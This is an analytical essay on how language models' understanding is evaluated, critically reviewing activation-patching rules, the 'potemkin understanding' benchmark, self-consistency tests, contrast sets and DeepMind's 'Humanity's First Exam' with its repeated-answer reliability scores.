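The second step is activation patching. If it works, the information that affects the answer passes through that layer at that word. The copy trained with schemas passed all three rules on 76% of the examples, compared with 59% for the copy trained without them.

Habibi and colleagues argue that the internal test separates the two copies better than accuracy does, because the copies' pass rates differ by 17 points and their rates of correct names by only about five. But their rates of correct queries differ by 22 points. The accuracy results also include a partial-input test that separates the copies more clearly. When the schema was removed, the first copy's correct queries fell from 94% to zero, while the second copy still got 72% right, so only the first depended on the schema.

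The 59% pass rate is also a problem for the rules, because this copy had never seen a schema in training. The first rule requires only that the model's preference change, and an unfamiliar word in the prompt can change it without the model looking anything up. The paper is also inconsistent about how much training with schemas increased the average change in preference, giving 1.23 in the text and 0.93 in the table of results.

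Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-offs need calibrating on models whose methods are known, and that patching can put a model into a state it would not normally reach. They limit the proposal to tasks with a well-defined correct method. Such rules would be hard to write for Centaur, because psychologists disagree about how people make the choices it predicts. *Not Even Wrong (2025)* argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people think.

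Internal measurements are more useful when a model's outputs fit two explanations. Yoon and colleagues, for example, used them to show that open models had not simply ignored the word "not" when they gave the same answer with and without it. Outsiders can't make these measurements on most commercial models because the companies don't release the parameters.

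## Potemkin understanding: defining a concept and failing to apply it

Someone who can't look inside a model has to judge it by its answers, as an examiner judges a student. Developers often test their models on exams written for people, such as the SAT, and report the scores. A high score is usually good evidence that a student knows the subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that it is weaker evidence that a model does, because a model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would.

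### Keystones and potemkins

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, it can still test understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose the mistake.

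Their formal version, with some of the symbols changed, goes as follows:

- X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible examples of it.
- An interpretation is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 (valid) or a 0 (invalid). The correct interpretation is c.
- H is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and L is the set that language models might hold.
- A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts that only someone with the correct interpretation gets entirely right. If f is in H, and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c.
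- A model has potemkin understanding if f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ c. Any text it gets wrong is a potemkin.

The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

As an invented example, suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some expect lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others accept any three short lines.

| Poem | Correct | Person A | Person B | Model |
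|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, about snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5-8-5, about snow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5-7-5, about a printer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 5-8-5 poem alone forms a keystone set, because A and B both wrongly accept it. The model correctly rejects it and so passes the exam, but it also wrongly rejects the poem about a printer, which makes that poem a potemkin.

This result depends on which human mistakes are on the list. If some people believe that a haiku must be about nature, they will give the same three answers as the model. The exam would then also have to include the printer poem, and the model would fail the exam.

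Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test of models if L = H. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that every interpretation in L is also in H.

The framework also does not account for slips. Someone who knows the rule may still miscount the syllables in a line, but H contains only settled misunderstandings. A single wrong answer from a model makes f differ from c.

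### Thirty-two concepts

The researchers used definitions as keystones, on the assumption that anyone who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They judged 94.2% of the models' definitions correct, or 211 of 224. They then scored each model on three tasks, counting only the concepts it had defined correctly:

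- Classification: the model says whether an example fits the concept. The examples included poems, games written by economics doctoral students, and 40 posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting", which psychologists had labelled for biases.
- Generation: the model writes an example that meets certain constraints, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- Editing: the model changes an example so that it does, or does not, fit the concept.

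GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes. It then had to fill a gap in a poem with a word that rhymed with "out", and it wrote "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it answered that they do not.

Mancoridis and colleagues report failure rates, which they call potemkin rates, of 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. They doubled the classification figure so that guessing would give a rate of 1. The table gives the ordinary share of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models in each domain.

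| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Some of these failures may not come from misunderstanding the concept. In the game-theory generation task, a prompt could require every number in the payoff table to be different, so a model could build a sound game and still break the rule. No symmetric game can follow this rule literally, because two players who choose the same action must receive the same payoff. But symmetric games are only one of the nine concepts, so this conflict explains little of the 71%.

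The labels for the Reddit posts are also debatable, because they record the majority view of three psychologists about a stranger's state of mind. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, got 9% of the game-theory classifications wrong but 41% of the bias classifications.

### Doubled rates and the missing human scores

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. Correcting for guessing is reasonable, and Mancoridis and colleagues say that they did it. But 0.55 is easy to misread as meaning that more than half the answers were wrong. The doubling also makes classification look like the hardest task, when the models made the fewest mistakes on it. The post mistakenly halves the rates for generation and editing as well, which the researchers never doubled.

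The LessWrong post's more serious objection is that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* notes that academic exams don't always reflect students' abilities. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people who could define the concepts, so there is no human failure rate to compare with the models' 28% and 40%. The post guesses that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

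The researchers anticipated this objection and chose examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. In one, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then gave an impossible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. These hand-picked examples show that some of the errors look unlike human ones, but they don't show how many do.

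Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether a definition alone is too easy a test. In a simulation, they also required up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. In the conference version of their paper, the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 to 0.40, which they describe as a modest gain. But ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard, since a student with a 91% chance of getting each question right would manage it only 39% of the time.

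### Models that judge their own examples

A model might fail these tasks because it has a stable but mistaken idea of a concept, or because it applies the concept differently from one moment to the next. To find out which, the researchers asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own output in a separate query and asked whether it was an example. The incoherence score is

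incoherence = 2 × (share of cases in which the model disagrees with itself)

so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is what guessing would give. The score compares what a model produces with what it accepts, whereas a consistency score compares its answers to related questions.

The researchers' other automatic test started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five new questions on the same concept, answered them and graded its own answers. It also wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer and graded that. The researchers counted a potemkin each time the model marked an original answer wrong or an altered answer correct.

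In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong. The answer was right, so the mistake was in the grading. In general, if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong. The test misses the mistake if the model approves a wrong answer, so Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound.

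The table gives both results as ordinary shares, without the doubling.

| Model | Disagreed with itself about examples | Unexpected grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7% | 41% |
| All nine models | 11% | 31% |

The researchers conclude that the failures in their benchmark reflect incoherence as well as misunderstanding. This conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the other seven models gave contradictory answers in fewer than 10% of cases. Qwen2-VL did worst on the benchmark overall but was fairly coherent, so incoherence does not explain most of its mistakes.

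The lower bound is also less reliable than it sounds, because some of the mistakes it counts may have nothing to do with the concept. The grading prompt required the model to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, so a small error elsewhere in an answer could count as a potemkin. A single multiple-choice question is also a poor keystone, because a person can guess the answer.

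The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were very coherent but had more unexpected grades than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The LessWrong post notes this but offers no explanation. Either stricter grading or worse answers would produce this pattern.

### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

All these models are now old. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran a larger set of self-checks on ten models, using 491 concepts from benchmarks in medicine, finance and other fields. Two of their twelve tests closely resemble the incoherence test. The table, converted from the published scores, shows how often some of the models gave inconsistent answers.

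| Model | Own valid examples | Own invalid examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 18% | 72% |
| All ten models | 6% | 17% |

The two averages in the last row have a midpoint of about 11%, the same as in 2025. The concepts and prompts are different, so the match doesn't show that models have stopped improving. GPT-4o, which had contradicted its own answers in 32% of cases in the earlier study, was almost perfectly consistent on several of the new tests that involve examples. The score therefore depends as much on the choice of concepts and prompts as on the model.

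Newer models still failed some of the other checks. In one, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became the right answer, then tried to solve it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The scores do not show whether the models wrote faulty questions or failed to solve sound ones.

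As in an invariance test, a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these errors, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam. However, the comparison covered only ten models, and the link became much weaker when the researchers left out one of the twelve tests. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict errors on it.

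*KLEAR* (2026) also finds a gap between knowing and applying, but without using self-checks. It tested eight models on Korean questions that required the same knowledge but increasingly difficult applications of it. Even when the prompt supplied the knowledge, accuracy at the hardest level ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements that explained how to apply the knowledge raised accuracy by 3 to 15 points. People probably find these applications harder too, so the gap need not indicate a non-human kind of misunderstanding.

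In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), two small OpenAI models chose strategies in a simulated market. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried it out in one of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini carried it out in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the condition. Both models usually failed to describe the correct strategy, which accounts for much of their failure to carry it out.

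### Exam scores as evidence about models

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of psychological testing. Test designers choose and score questions using answers from a particular population, so the same score may mean something different for a test-taker outside that population. On a personality test, for example, a model that picks the same option every time can score close to the human average, because the test reverses the scoring of some items.

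They recommend checking for measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the ability or trait, and g is the group. If the equation holds, people and models of equal ability have the same chance of giving any pattern of answers. Researchers can test this statistically, but nobody can list every way a person or model might misunderstand a concept.

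The evidence on whether models and people find the same questions hard is mixed. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared 18 models with human test-takers in reading, US history and economics, and found that the answers tended to match best in reading. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews research in which models preserved much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varied widely between subjects. On a Brazilian national exam, ten models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were. Even a close match would not rule out potemkins, because a model could still have a misunderstanding that the exam misses.

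A correct definition may be particularly weak evidence that a model understands a concept, because models have read a great many definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models could tell when someone had used a term in the wrong context, but could not reliably judge whether a definition was correct.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on one sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. They object to inferring from this score that the model can use the concepts in other tasks, which a developer would have to test directly. A correct definition might still make correct use more likely, but their data can't show by how much, because the models gave only 13 wrong definitions to compare with the 211 right ones.

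Researchers could also test the assumption about people by asking them to define the same 32 concepts, giving the tasks to those who succeed, and grading their answers by the same rules. If these people rarely failed, the models' failures would be unusual, as Mancoridis and colleagues believe. If misunderstandings led them to fail a quarter of the classifications, a definition would not be a keystone even for people, and the models' failures would not be potemkins in the formal sense.

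## Humanity's First Exam: easy questions asked repeatedly and in variants

A single correct answer can come from a shortcut, memory or luck, so a tester may want several before giving credit. A consistency score gives a model credit only if the model answers every question in a related group correctly. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, built such groups by editing the questions in existing test sets. In November 2026 Google DeepMind extended the idea with an exam of very easy questions, which it gave to current models several times.

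### Contrast sets

To make a contrast set, an expert makes small edits to a test question, usually changing the right answer. In one dataset, a model sees two photographs and judges whether a sentence about them is true. One true sentence says that one of the photographs shows two chow dogs, alike in colour and pose, facing each other. Changing the dogs to cats, the number to three, or the matching colours to different ones makes it false. A model that responds only to the words these sentences share will get some of them wrong.

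The formal definition uses a distance d between inputs and a small number ε. The local decision boundary around an input x is the set of all nearby inputs with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set, normally one whose labels differ from the label of x. A model is consistent on C(x) if its answer ŷ(x′) equals y′ for every pair (x′, y′) in C(x). In practice, d has no formula, and the experts decide which edits are small.

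Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table shows five of the datasets. The last column is the share of sets in which the model got the original question and all its edited versions right.

| Task | Original questions | Edited questions | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
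| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions needing arithmetic on a passage (F1 in the first two columns) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching phrases in a sentence | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Some of the drop in the last column is inevitable, because a model has more chances to make a mistake in a set of questions than in a single one. A useful comparison is the score the model would get if its errors were randomly distributed.

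In the phrase-attachment task, each set has two sentences. If the errors were random, the parser (a program that works out grammatical structure) would get both right in about 30% of sets (0.647 × 0.460). It did so in only 17.3%. Its errors fell in different sets more often than chance would predict, as a fixed habit would cause. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs with "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs with "demanded". A parser that always attaches the last phrase to the same word gets one sentence right and the other wrong, as the "not" rule did on Niven and Kao's mirrored items.

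On the yes-or-no questions, by contrast, RoBERTa's errors were clustered in a minority of the sets. The sets average nearly six questions, and if the errors were random, about 17% of sets that size would be fully correct. RoBERTa got 59% fully correct.

Models might score lower on the edited questions because those questions are harder. Gardner and colleagues tested one another on four of the datasets, and their scores barely changed on film reviews (94.3% to 93.9%). On a dataset about what pronouns and names refer to, their scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so added difficulty probably explains part of the model's drop.

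Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets, like other behavioural tests, are better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. They advise experts to write the edits without looking at any model's answers, since otherwise the test will be tailored to that model's quirks. DeepMind, by contrast, chose its questions by looking at models' answers.

### Families of four easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs in the "forefront" have no steam rising from them (four). Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order (green, yellow, white, blue, blue).

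Each family begins with a seed question. According to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026), the other three prompts change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the families include images and the other 57 are text only.

The developers began with social media posts in which people had shared elementary mistakes by new models. From these and a pilot set of 500 prompts they drew up a list of 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or obeying a restriction on the form of an answer. They then wrote new seeds for each ability. Like CheckList's minimum functionality tests, the seeds are supposed to be easy and to test one thing at a time. A seed also had to meet these conditions:

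- At least one of five models made at least one mistake on it in four attempts.
- The task and the mistake are easy to explain.
- People can solve it with common sense or by looking, without expertise.
- A mistake by a leading model would look absurd.

In May and June 2026, 321 seeds qualified. The final exam uses fewer than half of them and covers 20 of the 23 abilities.

Some of the prompts are harder than they sound. The neon sign question requires the model to read five colours, and a model that got each one right 99% of the time would get all five right only about 95% of the time. In the mug question, the model has to decide where the forefront ends.

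### Right once and right every time

Developers often report whether a model solves a problem in at least one of several attempts. Kelly and colleagues wanted to know whether it succeeds in all of them, a measure they take from Yao and colleagues (2024). The two are easy to confuse in print:

- pass@k is the share of prompts with at least one correct answer in k attempts.
- pass^k is the share of prompts with k correct answers in k attempts.

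If a model has the same chance p of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 4, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%. With a single attempt, both measures equal ordinary accuracy.

The exam's main score, family pass^4, extends this to variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. *GSM-Symbolic* had also tested models on variants of a problem but reported average accuracy. Kelly and colleagues believe theirs is the first benchmark to combine repeated runs with variants across basic text and image tasks.

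DeepMind sampled each prompt six times, Faisal reports, with no system prompt, web search or code. Six answers allow 15 different selections of four, and a standard estimate of pass^4 is the share of those selections that contain no mistake. If c of the six answers are correct, the estimate is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Five correct answers out of six then earn 5/15, or a third of a point, and four earn only 1/15. If DeepMind used this estimate, one slip in six attempts cost a model two-thirds of the credit for that prompt.

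Family pass@4 is the lenient counterpart. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once, which could mean one correct answer anywhere in the family or at least one for each of its four prompts. Only the second reading would show that the model can answer every question.

DeepMind tested 18 models. The five best scored between 96% and 98% on single answers and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4.

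| Model | Single answers | Families right every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96–98% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | – | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues subtract the strict family score from the lenient one and call the result the Family Reliability Gap. They present it as the difference between what a model can do and what it does reliably. The gap ranges from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model. But the lenient score is at or near 100% for nearly every model, so the gap adds little information beyond the strict score.

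By the strict score, about one family in thirteen contained at least one mistake among Astra's 16 answers. Astra got 2.2% of individual answers wrong, or about one in 45. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, misreads the strict score as meaning that Astra gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong.

With only 136 families, a strict score near 80% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The exam therefore separates Astra from Carbon fairly clearly, but Carbon's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 could be chance.

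### Random slips or weak spots

Strict scores would fall even if models made only random errors. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent answers all right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen all right 61.4% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The table compares such predictions with the observed scores, using 97% as a typical figure for the top five and the full range of 96% to 98% for Carbon.

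| | If 16 answers were independent | If 4 answers were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Top five, average | 61.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 52–72% | 85–92% | 80.5% |

The models did far better than they would have if their errors were random. Even Carbon, the lowest scorer of the five, beat the highest prediction that assumed 16 independent answers. The errors must therefore be clustered, with many in a few question families and none in most others.

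A rough calculation shows how strongly Astra's errors clustered in particular families. At an error rate of 2.2%, Astra would average 0.35 mistakes per family of 16 answers. Only 7.6% of families contained any mistake, so those families averaged about 4.6 wrong answers each. If the errors had been random, the average would have been about 1.2.

The column for four independent answers describes a model that gets each prompt either right every time or wrong every time, with independent results across the prompts in a family. The observed scores are close to that column, but they could arise in other ways. Astra's 4.6 wrong answers per failed family might come from one prompt that it almost always gets wrong, which would suggest that it can't do that version of the task. They might also come from two prompts that it gets wrong about half the time, which would suggest that it can do the task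 but does so unreliably. Comparing pass@4 and pass^4 on individual prompts would help to separate these cases.

Clustering also changes what the results imply for longer jobs. Rojas notes in an article on the exam's launch that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks if the errors compound. At 97% per step, with independent errors, failure becomes more likely than success after 23 steps. If the errors are clustered, the average error rate is a poor guide, because a job that avoids the kinds of step the model gets wrong could run much longer, while a job that includes one might fail nearly every time.

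Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. These shares are high partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. If all the visual errors came from those prompts and all the other errors from text prompts, a prompt with an image would be about twice as likely to be answered wrongly. Some of the other errors probably involved images too, which would make the true ratio higher.

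A model with 97% accuracy and the same mix of errors would therefore get at most 1.9% of text prompts wrong and at least 3.8% of prompts with images. The text-only error rate is small, and it is more relevant to whether a model understands language.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

The exam's makers looked for easy questions that models fail, starting from publicised mistakes, so its scores don't estimate how often models get easy questions wrong in general.

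Humanity's Last Exam used a harsher version of the same filter. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* reports that the organisers put 70,000 candidate questions to leading models and kept the 13,000 that proved too difficult. The University of Sydney (2026) attributes the very low first scores to this filter, which excluded any question the models of the day could answer.

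A question could become a seed for Humanity's First Exam if a panel of five models, each answering it four times, made at least one mistake in the 20 answers. If every model has a 1% chance of getting a question wrong each time, the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, so nearly one in five such questions would qualify. Some seeds may therefore have entered the exam by chance, and models would usually get them right when asked again. This makes the high single-answer scores less surprising, especially since the top models are newer than the panel.

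The choice of panel could also affect the ranking. The panel had two Gemini models, two Claude models and one GPT model, so Google and Anthropic each had twice as many models as OpenAI whose mistakes could end up in the exam. If newer models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the exam is slightly harder for Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 than for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the process to avoid this bias, but nobody has shown that it explains any of Astra's lead.

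DeepMind could measure some of these effects with the answers it already has. The failure requirement applied only to the seeds, and the variants came afterwards. If models do worse on the seeds than on their variants, the selection has lowered the scores. If newer Gemini and Claude models do especially badly on the seeds, the choice of models for the panel has affected the scores too.

Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters got each seed in the final exam right, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Selection raised that average, because it leaves out any seed that two or more raters got wrong. The best models still scored about 97%, even though the questions were chosen partly because models fail them.

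People might therefore do badly under the strict rule as well. If their errors were independent, raters with 90.8% accuracy would get four answers in a row right only 68% of the time. Their errors are probably clustered too, so the true figure could be much higher. Measuring it would require the same people to answer all four prompts in a family several times. Without that comparison, the exam shows that models are not perfectly reliable on easy questions, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people.

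Strict scores are also sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. One wrong expected answer is enough to fail a family for a model that answers correctly, and Astra failed about ten families. The human check makes such mistakes unlikely for the seeds. On the stricter reading of family pass@4, the top models' perfect scores would rule them out for nearly all the prompts.

Scores may fall on later versions of the exam even if no model gets worse, because DeepMind plans to update it with everyday questions that current models still get wrong. It is collecting these through a public competition that runs until 15 December 2026. To track progress, it would need to keep some of the old questions. It has published only 112 of the 544 prompts, so memorisation should be less of a problem than it was with GSM8K.

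### Open theorems and miscounted mugs

Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with AI's recent achievements, including gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked proofs on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A person who could do such work would have no trouble counting mugs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the predecessor of the exam's top model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems before it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

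A model can do the first and fail at the second partly because a search for a proof needs to succeed only once, provided that a proof-checking program can reject the failures. Humanity's First Exam requires success every time and gives the model no checker. A system with a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts, but its pass^4 on the same problem would be one in a hundred million.

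But luck and repetition can't fully explain the proofs. If a model made random mistakes in 3% of steps and never corrected them, it would almost never complete a thousand-step proof. Either it makes far fewer mistakes in mathematics than in reading pictures, or it finds and corrects them as it goes. Both explanations are compatible with the clustered errors in the exam.

The failures are also surprising because people who have advanced skills normally have simple ones too. Mancoridis and colleagues objected to judging models by exam scores for a similar reason. A model's training may give it far more practice at algebra than at following a path through a picture. The contrast between advanced and simple skills is real, but the exam's makers deliberately made it as striking as possible by keeping only questions on which a failure would look absurd.

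Whether the failures count against understanding depends on their cause. Someone with poor eyesight who miscounts the mugs still understands counting, and the same may be true of a model that misreads an image. Proving a theorem also doesn't show that a model can read a picture, because the tasks have little in common. A model can therefore understand number theory well and spatial layouts poorly.

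Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, which offers some evidence about the causes of the errors. When extra reasoning corrects a text answer, the model probably had the necessary ability but failed to use it the first time. A visual error that remains after extra reasoning is more likely to start with what the model extracts from the image. Developers can often make text answers more reliable by using more computation, but they may have to improve the model itself to fix visual errors.
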